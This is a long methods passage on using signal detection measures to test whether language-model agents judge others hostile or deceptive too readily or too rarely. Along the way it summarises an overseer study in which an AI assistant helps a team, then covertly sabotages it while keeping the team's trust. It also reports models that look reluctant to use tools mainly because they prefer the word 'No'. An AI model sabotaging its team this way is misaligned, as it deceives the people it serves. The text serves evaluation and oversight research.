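An agent may answer "Yes" to "Does this agent mean harm?" because it suspects harm or because it tends to say "Yes" whatever the question, and the criterion doesn't separate these two causes. A model may also prefer whichever option comes first, so Laubrock asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for a word, though, because the word keeps its meaning in both versions.

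Reversing the question does. The tester also asks "Is this agent's purpose harmless?", so that "No" becomes the hostile reading, and records that answer as "hostile". A preference for "No" makes hostile readings rarer under the direct question and more common under the reversed one. Dong and colleagues write this in terms of the crossing point τ, the point on a scale of evidence at which a curve fitted to the answers passes one half:

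τ (direct) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

Here τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "No", which is negative if the agent prefers "Yes". The threshold τ_d is half the sum of the two crossing points, and b is half their difference.

The same arithmetic works for c if d′ is about equal under both questions. Agent B has a c of −0.5 under the direct question. If it again calls 93% of hostile agents and 31% of harmless ones hostile when the question is reversed, its c is still −0.5, so b is 0 and the agent does need little evidence to call somebody hostile. If the reversed question instead gives 69% hits and 7% false alarms, d′ is still 2 but c is +0.5. The two values of c then average 0 and b is −0.5, so the apparent suspicion is entirely a preference for "Yes". Training this agent to be less suspicious would be a mistake, because its evidence threshold is already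 neutral.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 16 models. Their standard question asked whether using a tool was a wise choice, and three reversed questions asked whether it was unwise, a mistake, or something the person should avoid. On the standard question, all 16 models looked reluctant to act. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said "Yes" to only 15% to 20% of the standard questions, but with one exception they also said "Yes" to only 9% to 26% of the reversed ones. They favoured "No" whether it implied that using the tool was wise or unwise. For GLM-4-32B, the crossing point of +2.56 split into a τ_d of −0.86 and a b of +3.42, on an evidence scale from −3 to +3. In all four models, b was between 3 and 4 and τ_d was within one unit of zero, so nearly all the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No".

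The other 12 models stayed reluctant after the correction. Five of them looked more reluctant under the reversed questions, saying "Yes" to 75–90% of the claims that an action was unwise or a mistake. The researchers also ran a model that returns a probability, so it can't favor one answer word over another. Its b was −0.20, with an error of 0.24, as expected if the method works.

The exact sizes of b are less certain because answers to reversed questions were noisier and the crossing points of the three Qwen3.5 models lay beyond the end of the scale, where Dong and colleagues trust only the sign. The simple "Yes" rates support the same conclusion for these four models without curve fitting.

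Paraphrasing the question can't replace reversing it, because "Yes" still means acting and a preference for "No" still looks like caution. The researchers tried five paraphrases, including whether a tool was "appropriate" or "makes sense", and for each one 15 or all 16 models still looked reluctant.

The correct answers to the direct and reversed questions about hostility must also always be opposite. "Is this agent friendly?" would not work as the reversed question, because many suppliers are neither hostile nor friendly. An agent that judged these suppliers perfectly would answer "No" to both questions and appear biased toward "No".

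### Hit rates and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1

Suppose an agent catches all 20 hostile partners in a test and accuses 2 of the 20 harmless ones. Its hit rate is 1, z(1) is infinite, and so is d′. But a larger test would probably include a hostile partner that the agent misses.

The usual solution is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each of the four outcomes:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (hostile cases + 1)

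FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (harmless cases + 1)

For this agent, H becomes 20.5/21 = .976 and FA becomes 2.5/21 = .119, so d′ is 3.16 and c is −0.40. Another common correction, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, by half a case. It gives an H of .975 and leaves FA at .10, so d′ is 3.24 and c is −0.34.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, cut-off and number of trials, and compared the average estimate with the true d′. The log-linear correction was more accurate in most conditions and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. In one condition with 100 trials, a true d′ of 1 and a judge that labelled 95% of noise trials as signals, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56.

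Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, preferred the 1/(2N) rule and cited an earlier objection that Hautus's conditions were unrealistic because they included judges with extremely low cut-offs. But a test for excessive hostile readings may well include such a judge, so the log-linear correction is the better choice here. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task*, a later comparison, found that two other rules had the smallest average squared error, one of them an adaptive version of the log-linear correction. All the corrections matter less as the number of cases grows. The tester should apply the same one to every agent and condition, including those with no extreme rates, because correcting only one of two agents can create a difference between them.

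Ratings reduce the need for corrections. Hautus suggests merging neighbouring rating classes until no boundary has a rate of 0 or 1.

### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence of hostility varies as much among hostile agents as among harmless ones. That may not be true, because some hostile agents act openly and others are careful to leave no trace, while most harmless agents look alike.

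Suppose the harmless curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hostile curve has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. An agent rates each case from 1 (certainly harmless) to 6 (certainly hostile), and its five boundaries lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The table shows what the tester finds when using each boundary in turn as the cutoff for "hostile".

| Counts as "hostile" | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ by the usual formula |
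|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 | .40 | .006 | −0.25 | −2.5 | 2.25 |
| Rating of 5 or 6 | .60 | .07 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 1.75 |
| Rating of 4 to 6 | .77 | .31 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Rating of 3 to 6 | .89 | .69 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rating of 2 to 6 | .96 | .93 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

All five rows describe the same agent and the same evidence, but the usual formula gives values of d′ from 0.25 to 2.25. If the tester had only yes/no answers and asked the agent to be more careful about accusing others, the agent might move its cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5. Its d′ would rise from 1.25 to 1.75, and the tester would conclude that the instruction had made the agent better at recognising hostility, when the agent had only started to require more evidence before judging something hostile.

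The table also contains the solution. Each time z(FA) rises by 1, z(H) rises by 0.5. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives the z-transformed ROC curve, or z-ROC, which is a straight line if both evidence curves are normal. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the hostile curve, here 1/2. A slope of 1 means equal spread. A slope below 1 means that hostile cases vary more, and a slope above 1 means that harmless cases do. Once the tester knows s, a different measure of sensitivity takes the place of d′:

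d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

This gives 1.26 in every row of the table. The corresponding criterion is

c_a = −√2 × s / [√(1 + s²) × (1 + s)] × [z(H) + z(FA)]

It runs from 1.16 in the top row to −1.37 in the bottom row, as it should, since each row has a different cut-off. When s is 1, the two formulas reduce to d′ and c.

Estimating s requires at least two points on the ROC curve, and in practice several. Yes/no answers collected under one set of instructions give only one point, which is consistent with any slope.

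### Cacioli's study of language models as signal detectors

Cacioli checked this assumption for three small language models: Llama-3-8B before and after training to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained Mistral-7B. The study used factual questions, not hostility judgments. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 168,000 answers. A correct answer was the signal, an incorrect one was the noise, and the evidence was the average probability the model gave to the words of its own answer.

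The z-ROC slope ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. A slope below 1 means the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The two instruction-trained models had slopes further below 1 than the model without instruction training, and further below 1 than people in typical memory experiments, whose slope is about 0.80. These slopes come from a model's confidence in its own answers, so they can't be applied to hostility judgments, but they do make equal variance a poor default assumption for language models.

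Cacioli predicted before collecting the data that temperature would change the criterion but not sensitivity, but both changed. For the untrained Llama-3, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 on one question set and raised the AUC from .751 to .857. The model's share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the higher AUC did not reflect greater knowledge. Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answer the model writes, and therefore the case being judged.

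In a hostility test the cases stay fixed, so this would happen only if the agent wrote out its reasoning before answering. But temperature can also affect yes/no answers directly. A model with log-odds of 1.10 in favour of "hostile" always says "hostile" at a temperature close to 0, but says "harmless" a quarter of the time at a temperature of 1. This randomness moves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate toward one half and lowers d′, even though the log-odds separate hostile from harmless cases just as well. The tester should therefore use the agent's normal operating temperature and shouldn't use temperature to move the cut-off.

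Instructions did not consistently move the criterion alone either. Prompts asking Cacioli's models to be cautious shifted it by at most 0.11 and also lowered sensitivity (d_a) by 0.11 to 0.25, while Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts mainly moved the criterion for refusing requests. The two studies measured different judgments, so each judgment needs its own check of whether an instruction leaves sensitivity unchanged.

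Cacioli's results also show that a fitted d_a can be unreliable. At a temperature of 1, Mistral had a d_a of 1.97 and the instruction-trained Llama-3 had 1.39, and Cacioli concluded that Mistral was better at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. But Llama-3 had the higher AUC, .773 against Mistral's .713. With normal curves, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of about .92, so the fitted model describes Mistral's answers badly. Part of the problem was that Cacioli sorted the evidence into 20 intervals of equal width, many of which were nearly empty for Mistral. With intervals that held equal numbers of answers, Mistral's d_a was between 1.45 and 1.59, depending on the temperature. A tester who uses ratings can have the same problem if an agent puts nearly every case into one or two classes, and should report the AUC alongside d_a.

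### How many cases are enough

Another 200 hostile cases written in the same way would give a slightly different hit rate. The standard error describes how much d′ and c would vary between such tests. The usual approximation for d′ is

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (N_hostile × φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (N_harmless × φ(z(FA))²) ]

where N is the number of cases of each kind and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The criterion is half of a sum of the same two z values, and errors in the two are independent because they come from different cases. Its standard error is therefore half as large:

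SE(c) = ½ × SE(d′)

Say agent B has judged 200 hostile and 200 harmless cases. The hostile cases contribute 0.0186 to the variance of d′ and the harmless cases 0.0086, so the standard error of d′ is √0.0272 ≈ 0.165. The standard error of c is about 0.08. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value in about 95% of tests. It runs from 1.68 to 2.32 for d′ and from −0.66 to −0.34 for c. The interval for c is entirely below zero, so the lean toward "hostile" is well established.

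With 20 cases of each kind, the standard errors would be 0.52 for sensitivity and 0.26 for the criterion c. The interval for c would run from −1.01 to +0.01, which includes a neutral cut-off. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, and comparing two agents takes even more. If both agents had B's rates and each judged its own 200 cases of each kind, the difference between their criteria would have a standard error of about 0.12, so the test would be unlikely to detect a true difference of 0.1.

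*The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives an example in which a judge has 10 hits on 14 signal trials and 4 false alarms on 14 noise trials, for a d′ of 1.13. The 95% interval is 0.15 to 2.20, which ranges from almost no sensitivity to more than agent B has. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested their three closed frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost, compared with 850 for the open-weight models, so their d′ for any one frontier model is a rough estimate.

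Suero and colleagues simulated tests with 20 to 80 cases of each kind and found that the approximation severely overestimated the variance of d′ in some of them. An earlier simulation they cite showed the same overestimate when d′ was high relative to the number of trials. Suero and colleagues recommend an exact method, which calculates z for every possible number of hits and weights each value by its probability.

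Both methods treat every answer as independent, so they understate the standard error when answers are related. Suppose a tester has 20 hostile and 20 harmless cases and asks the agent about each one ten times. With 200 answers of each kind, the formula gives a standard error of 0.165 for agent B. But if the agent answers the same way every time, the repeats add no information, and the true standard error is 0.52. Language models come close to this. Dong and colleagues ran nine models a second time with different random choices, and each repeated its earlier answer on 93% to 100% of the questions.

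Resampling, also called the bootstrap, handles this if the tester resamples whole cases. From a test with 200 cases, the tester draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each case drawn, and recalculates d′ and c. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the values for each number form its interval. Cases that share material should be drawn together. Laubrock kept each human text in one group with every AI text derived from it, and Dong and colleagues kept all the questions about one situation together. In the broker example, the four cases of a quad would form a group. To compare two agents on the same cases, the tester uses the same draw for both in each round and records the difference, which removes the variation caused by some cases being hard for both agents.

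The choice of group affects how reliable a test appears. Dong and colleagues split their questions into random halves and checked how well the sensitivities from one half matched those from the other. The reliability was .959 when they split by tool and .906 when they split by situation, because splitting by tool can put questions about the same situation in both halves.

Resampling gives an interval but doesn't show how much the cases differ from each other. A hierarchical model does. It treats each case as having its own tendency to attract "hostile" answers and estimates how widely these tendencies vary:

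z(probability of answering "hostile") = −c + d′x + u

Here x is ½ for a hostile case and −½ for a harmless one, and u is the case's own shift, which averages 0 across cases. Without u, the equation gives z(H) = −c + ½d′ and z(FA) = −c − ½d′, which are equivalent to the usual formulas. The model can also include a shift for each agent or each wording of the question, and Cacioli suggests such models for combining results from several conditions. Each case needs several answers, from repeated questions or from different agents, because with only one the model can't distinguish a case that attracts "hostile" answers from a random "hostile" answer.

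A hierarchical model gives a larger d′ than pooled answers do. It divides the distance between the curves by the randomness in the judge's answers to a single case, while the pooled d′ also counts the differences between cases as spread. If u has a standard deviation of 1, a judge with a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5 in the hierarchical model has a d′ of 1.41 and a c of −0.35 when the tester pools its answers. Testers can compare agents only if they calculated each agent's numbers in the same way.

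## Reading published tests of AI models for both kinds of error

Researchers have published many tests in which a language model judges whether somebody is lying or causing harm on purpose. Few of the papers report d′ or c, but a reader can calculate both if a paper gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, or enough data to work them out. The tests closest to hostility judgments ask a model whether a statement is a lie, or whether a team member is sabotaging the team.

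### Finding the two rates

In a lie-detection test, the lie is the signal, so papers usually report the hit rate as "lie accuracy" or "deception accuracy". "Truth accuracy" is the correct-rejection rate, so FA is 1 minus truth accuracy. Computer scientists call the hit rate "recall" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Precision, the share of accusations that are correct, can't replace either rate because it depends on how common hostile cases are. Agent B's precision is 75% when half the agents it meets are hostile and 25% when a tenth are.

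Some studies report only accuracy and "truth bias", the share of statements that the model judged true. If half the statements are lies, the two rates follow:

H = ½ + accuracy − truth bias

FA = 1½ − accuracy − truth bias

For any other mixture the reader also needs the share of lies.

### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight language models whether the writers of 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews were lying or telling the truth. One prompt was neutral. In a second, they warned the models that the text might be deceptive, and in a third, they told the models that half of the texts were deceptive. The table shows results for three of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

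| Model | Prompt | H | FA | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neutral | .53 | .14 | 69.5% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Warning | .80 | .61 | 59.5% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Half are lies | .74 | .48 | 63.0% | 0.69 | −0.30 |
| o3 | Neutral | .59 | .25 | 67.0% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| o3 | Warning | .75 | .26 | 74.5% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| o3 | Half are lies | .60 | .26 | 67.0% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
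| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | .10 | .01 | 54.5% | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Warning | .12 | .02 | 55.0% | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | Half are lies | .27 | .03 | 62.0% | 1.27 | 1.25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned toward "truthful" under the neutral prompt and toward "lying" under the warning. The difference in c is 1.06, with a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 1.33. Its d′ also seems to have fallen by 0.59, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from 0.05 to 1.14. Both intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent, because the paper gives only totals and a paired comparison needs each model's answer to each review.

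Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1's d′ is about as high as that of the other two models, because it seldom called anything a lie but was usually right when it did. Its accuracy was only 54.5%, close to what guessing would give. The d′ estimate is rough, since it rests on a single false alarm (with two, d′ would be 0.77). The paper's wording can also mislead, because the main text gives GPT-4.1's "deception detection accuracy" as 54.5%, which is its overall accuracy. The appendix gives its accuracy on lies as 10%.

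Barkett and colleagues interpret the combination of high truth accuracy and low lie accuracy as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A preference for the word "truthful" would produce the same rates, and because none of the three prompts reversed the question, the results don't distinguish the two explanations. The researchers concede that the models had probably seen the 2011 reviews in training, though they consider the effect negligible.

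### Seven theories of lying

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash a system prompt that described one of seven psychological theories of deception. Truth-default theory, for example, holds that most communication is honest and that people believe each other by default. The verifiability approach holds that liars avoid details that others could check. In half the runs, the model also received passages from the academic literature on the theory. Together, the four models made 39,200 judgments of 700 statements.

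Accuracy differed by only eight percentage points between theories, while the share of statements judged true ran from 32% to 88%. Markowitz and Levine concluded that a theory gave the models a decision rule and no better ability to tell lies from truths. The rates for hotel reviews, where each theory has 400 judgments of truths and 400 of lies without the extra passages, support them:

| Theory in the prompt | H | FA | Accuracy | d′ | c |
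|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | .70 | .29 | 70.6% | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Verifiability approach | .65 | .21 | 71.9% | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Four-factor theory | .28 | .07 | 60.5% | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | .30 | .04 | 63.0% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Information manipulation theory | .14 | .01 | 56.4% | 1.16 | 1.66 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | .16 | .01 | 57.4% | 1.32 | 1.67 |
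| Truth-default theory | .035 | .0025 | 51.6% | 1.00 | 2.31 |

Sensitivity is similar for all seven, but the criterion differs by 2.3 standard deviations. Accuracy is 20 points lower under truth-default theory than under the verifiability approach, almost entirely because the models rarely answered "lie". These figures pool four models, so they don't describe any single model exactly.

Pooling results across kinds of material is more misleading. The next table shows results for the prompt based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's idea that liars leak their real emotions, again without the extra passages.

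| Material | Truths | Lies | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 100 | 100 | .30 | .04 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Opinions about friends | 100 | 100 | .37 | .31 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Court transcripts | 60 | 61 | .74 | .47 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Students denying that they cheated | 94 | 18 | .76 | .75 | 0.04 | −0.70 |
| The same kind of denial, with the interviewer's questions | 62 | 5 | .90 | .68 | 0.81 | −0.88 |
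| All five pooled | 416 | 284 | .46 | .42 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The pooled d′ of 0.09 is lower than the d′ for four of the five kinds of material. The cheating interviews supplied 38% of the truths but only 8% of the lies, and the models called most of the interviewees liars. The interviews therefore added many false alarms but few hits to the totals, which hid the sensitivity the models showed elsewhere. A reader should calculate d′ and c separately for each set of cases and distrust a paper that gives only pooled rates.

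The uneven mixture also distorts accuracy and truth bias. Across all the material, truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy, 57.9%, because its models judged 88% of statements true and 59% of them were true. A perfect judge would have a "truth bias" of 59% on these statements.

### Why criteria from different tests cannot be ranked

The values of c in the last table don't establish that the models became more suspicious when the subject was cheating, because c measures how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the two curves, and each set of cases has its own midpoint.

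Suppose a buying agent calls another agent hostile whenever the evidence of hostility exceeds 1 on some scale. In one test, harmless agents average 0 on this scale and hostile agents average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The buying agent has a hit rate of .50 and a false-alarm rate of .16, so its d′ is 1 and its c is +0.5. A second test uses curt harmless agents, which average 1, and more openly hostile agents, which average 2, with the same standard deviation. With the same cut-off, the buying agent now has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .50, so its d′ is still 1 but its c is −0.5. It looks charitable in the first test and suspicious in the second only because the cases differ.

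A student who denies cheating may similarly sound guilty to a language model whether or not the student cheated. If so, the models may have used the same cut-off for interviews and hotel reviews. Or they may have lowered it when they read an interrogation. The published rates fit both explanations, so they don't justify ranking a model tested on interviews as more suspicious than one tested on reviews. To rank the models, a tester needs to put them on a shared scale, either by giving both the same cases or by including enough common cases in both tests to line up their scales. Barkett and colleagues' comparison between prompts is sound in this respect because all three prompts came with hotel reviews from the same test set.

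### Overseers in human-AI teams

*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* comes closest to testing a hostility judgment. It used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, that played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for ten rounds, then tried to make the team fail while giving enough good answers to keep the players' trust. A language model read the record and judged whether the assistant was malicious.

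The researchers tested records of ten rounds, five rounds and one round. For the longer records they report only accuracy, which does not determine c. OpenAI's o3 judged 82.0% of the ten-round records correctly, and half of those records were malicious. That accuracy is consistent with 82% hits and 18% false alarms (d′ = 1.83, c = 0), with 95% hits and 31% false alarms (c = −0.57), or with 69% hits and 5% false alarms (c = +0.57). An AUC alone does not determine c either.

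For single rounds, the paper reports both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Both were 0 before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), because no model called any round malicious. This is an extreme bias toward charitable judgments, with a c above 2, but it leaves d′ unknown. The researchers call the pattern "benign bias" and connect it with sycophancy. They may have contributed to it by telling the model in the prompt that a helpful assistant is sometimes wrong and that people can be too quick to distrust it.

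The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 50 rounds, half of them malicious. On the remaining 22 teams, it caught every malicious round and wrongly accused the assistant in 17.8% of the others. The log-linear correction for a hit rate of 1 requires the number of malicious rounds, which the paper doesn't give directly. The assistant attacked in 260 rounds overall, and the three training teams had between 25 and 45 of those, leaving 215 to 235. If 215 remained, H becomes 215.5/216 = .998, d′ is about 3.8 and c is about −0.96.

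Much of that d′ comes from the correction. When a judge misses nothing in n cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, here 1.4%. That rate would give a d′ of 3.1 and a c of −0.64, so the data show high sensitivity and a bias toward "malicious" but don't establish how large either is. Even that limit on the miss rate assumes that rounds played by the same team are independent.

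It is also unclear what the model learned. According to the main text, the overseer could not see the correct answers to the trivia questions, but the prompt in the appendix includes them. A judge with that information could call every wrong answer sabotage, which would catch every attack involving a wrong answer and raise false alarms only on the assistant's honest mistakes. The paper reports that simple rules do not easily identify the malicious behaviour. A separate false-alarm rate for honest mistakes would help show whether the model relied on this rule.

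### Was the defection deliberate?

Noisy games pose the same problem in a purer form, because a partner's move can go wrong by accident. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move flips to its opposite with probability ε. They derive how many defections in h rounds a player should blame on accidents:

k\* = ½ × (h + ln[pʰ / (1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / ε]), rounded down

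Here p is the player's estimate of the chance that a cooperative partner will still intend to cooperate in the next round. The term ln[(1 − ε)/ε] is the strength of the evidence in one move, and it shrinks as accidents become more common. The term with p moves the cut-off. At ε = 0.10 and over five rounds, a player blames up to three defections on accidents if p = .99, two if p = .95, and one if p = .50. All three players see equally informative moves but differ in how readily they infer hostility.

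Mahadew and Shock tested the idea on Bayesian agents, not language models. They report scores and cooperation rates, but readers can't work out hits and false alarms from these. When two of their agents played each other, cooperation fell to 25% as ε rose from 0.10 to 0.15. Part of that fall came from retaliation, and a player that reads retaliation as deliberate has made no error.

Experiments with language models have the same limitation. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 how the previous round had ended, then recorded whether each model apologised and whether it cooperated next. The 8,640 records include many defections by a partner, but they don't mark any of these as accidental or deliberate, and the models did not have to say which they thought each one was. *Will Systems of LLM Agents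 Cooperate* included accidental moves but measured how aggressively the models played, not how they judged those moves.

A model that frequently defects or escalates doesn't necessarily often judge others to be hostile. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* estimated a model's belief about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. In one game, the model's probability of defecting surged once it was convinced that the opponent always cooperated. It defected because it had judged the opponent harmless and apparently saw a chance to exploit it.

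A tester could close this gap with little extra work by asking the model after each defection whether it was deliberate. The program that runs the game records which defections were accidents, so the tester could calculate both rates from the model's answers.

### Which way the models lean

The published tests show a lean that changes with the setting and is more often charitable than hostile. In Barkett and colleagues' study, c was above zero in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt. In Markowitz and Hancock's earlier study, *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), language models judged 67% to 99% of messages true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. The low ratings of malice that Wu and Shi found also suggest a charitable lean.

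Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the strongest bias toward suspicion. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested it in 12 studies. In one study, the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, according to Michigan State University's news site, MSUToday (2025). These rates give a d′ of about 0.21 and a c of about −0.97. At these rates, accuracy would be 53% with equal numbers of lies and truths, but 26% if only a tenth of the statements were lies. The paper's preprint reports that accuracy fell to 15.9% with a realistic mixture of liars and honest people.

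The same model was biased toward judging people's descriptions of their friends true. It judged 71.7% of those statements true and was right 57.5% of the time. If half the statements were lies, H was .36, FA was .21, d′ was 0.45 and c was +0.59. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) likewise found that truth bias varied much more between datasets than between languages.

These contrasts come from different material, so some of them may reflect the cases rather than the models' cut-offs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reversal is better evidence that a setting can change the lean, because only the prompt changed. Most of the models are also old. The newest with both rates are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in that study and the most inclined to believe people.

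## Fitting a response curve across levels of ambiguity

Because the criterion c depends on the cases in a test, a judge with a fixed cut-off can look suspicious in one test and charitable in another. A response curve avoids most of this problem. The tester places every case on one ambiguity scale, fixed independently of the judge, and plots the share of "hostile" answers at each point. The judge's cut-off is then a point on a scale that all judges share.

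Let x be a case's position on a scale from −3 (clearly harmless) to +3 (clearly hostile), with 0 where the evidence favours neither. The usual model of the curve is

P(hostile) = σ(a(x − τ))

Here σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at y = 0. The crossing point τ is therefore the value of x at which the judge answers "hostile" half the time. The slope a measures how sharply the answers change with the evidence. Near the crossing point, the share of "hostile" answers rises by about a/4 per step in x, which is 10 percentage points at a = 0.4 and 20 at a = 0.8. At a = 0 the curve is flat, so the evidence doesn't affect the answer.

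### Two agents that misread the same share of harmless cases

Agent C has a = 0.4 and τ = 0, and Agent D has a = 0.8 and τ = −1. Both call 31% of the clearly harmless cases at x = −2 hostile, because a(x − τ) is −0.8 for both.

| Position on the scale | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 17% |
| −2 | 31% | 31% |
| −1 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| +1 | 60% | 83% |
| +2 | 69% | 92% |
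| +3 | 77% | 96% |

C's crossing point is neutral, and its errors on harmless cases come from its shallow slope. D's slope is twice as steep, but its crossing point is one step too low.

Clearly harmless cases can't distinguish agents C and D, however many the tester uses. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the tester would need about 400 cases per agent at x = −1, about 100 at x = 0, and about 44 at x = +2. A test that counts only false alarms therefore leaves out the cases that best separate the two agents.

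Ambiguous cases alone, like the questionnaire's ambiguous vignettes, aren't enough either. D calls 69% of the cases at x = 0 hostile, but so would an agent with a = 0.4 and τ = −2. The tester needs cases on both sides of zero to estimate the slope and the crossing point, and cases in the middle to check whether the answers follow an S-shaped curve.

### Estimating the slope and the crossing point

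The calculation is easiest in log-odds, taken here from the shares of "hostile" and "harmless" answers. In the model, they form a straight line:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = ax − aτ

D's log-odds are −0.8 at x = −2 and +2.4 at x = +2. They rise by 3.2 over four steps, so a is 0.8, and they reach zero one step above −2, so τ is −1. With real answers, the tester runs a logistic regression on x, which finds the log-odds line that makes the observed answers most probable. The coefficient of x is a, and τ is minus the intercept divided by a.

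Because of that division, τ becomes unreliable as a approaches zero. Dong and colleagues fitted this curve to 44 open models' answers about whether to use a tool. They accept a crossing point only if a is at least 0.15 and the standard error of τ is at most 2. If τ falls outside their scale, which also runs from −3 to +3, they report only that it is above +3 or below −3. Of the 39 models they ran without reasoning, 27 met both conditions, and 21 of those had a τ within the scale. Llama-3.1-8B failed the first condition because its slope was 0.10, which makes its curve almost level.

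*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It marks poorly constrained fits, such as those where the answers on one side have reached their limit, and uses them only to draw conclusions about the direction of an effect. It also treats an interval that includes zero as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

The tester also needs many different cases at each level. *AMEL* (2026) measured how the preceding context shifts language models' judgments and found the largest shifts on items its author had labelled ambiguous and none on clear negatives. But the models had given nearly the same answer every time to 79% of those ambiguous items. An agent that calls 50% of the cases at x = 0 hostile may be calling the same half hostile every time, in which case the share depends on which cases the tester picked.

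### Why the crossing point is not a pure criterion

Suppose a test has harmless cases at x = −2 and hostile ones at x = +2. The distance between them is four steps on the scale, and d′ is the same distance in standard deviations of the judge's evidence. One standard deviation therefore covers 4/d′ steps. The criterion c is also measured in standard deviations, so in steps it is 4c/d′. In general,

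τ ≈ midpoint + distance × c/d′

In Dong and colleagues' test, the midpoint between the average negative score and the average positive one is −0.09, and the distance between them is 3.22, which gives

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 c/d′

The two sides of this equation correlated at .999 across their models. The crossing point (τ) depends on sensitivity (d′) as well as on the criterion (c). For example, a judge with a c of 0.5 would have a τ of about 0.7 if its d′ were 2 and about 1.5 if its d′ were 1.

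Suppose that training halves agent D's slope. This could be because the signs of hostility register half as strongly in D's evidence while its lean toward "hostile" stays the same, or because D's evidence becomes twice as noisy while D's cut-off stays at x = −1.

| Agent | a | τ | "Hostile" at x = −2 | "Hostile" at x = +2 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D before training | 0.8 | −1 | 31% | 92% | 1.88 | −0.44 |
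| D with weaker signs | 0.4 | −2 | 50% | 83% | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| D with noisier evidence | 0.4 | −1 | 40% | 77% | 0.98 | −0.24 |

With weaker signs, the crossing point τ moves a full step toward "hostile" while c hardly changes. A tester who looked only at τ would conclude that training had made the agent more suspicious, when it had mainly become worse at telling the cases apart. With noisier evidence, τ does not change and c moves toward zero, so a tester who looked only at c would conclude that the agent had become less suspicious.

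The tester should therefore report a, τ and c together, and read a change in τ as a change of criterion only if a has stayed about the same. In Dong and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family of models, a rises from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, and τ falls from above +3 to +0.14. The larger models look much less reluctant to act, but Dong and colleagues attribute part of the fall in τ to rising sensitivity. They found a clearer difference in criterion between two releases of Mistral-Small-24B. The releases are the same size, but one has a τ of +2.18 and the other −1.10, and a change in sensitivity can't move the crossing point from one side of the midpoint to the other.

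### Answers that don't follow an S-shaped curve

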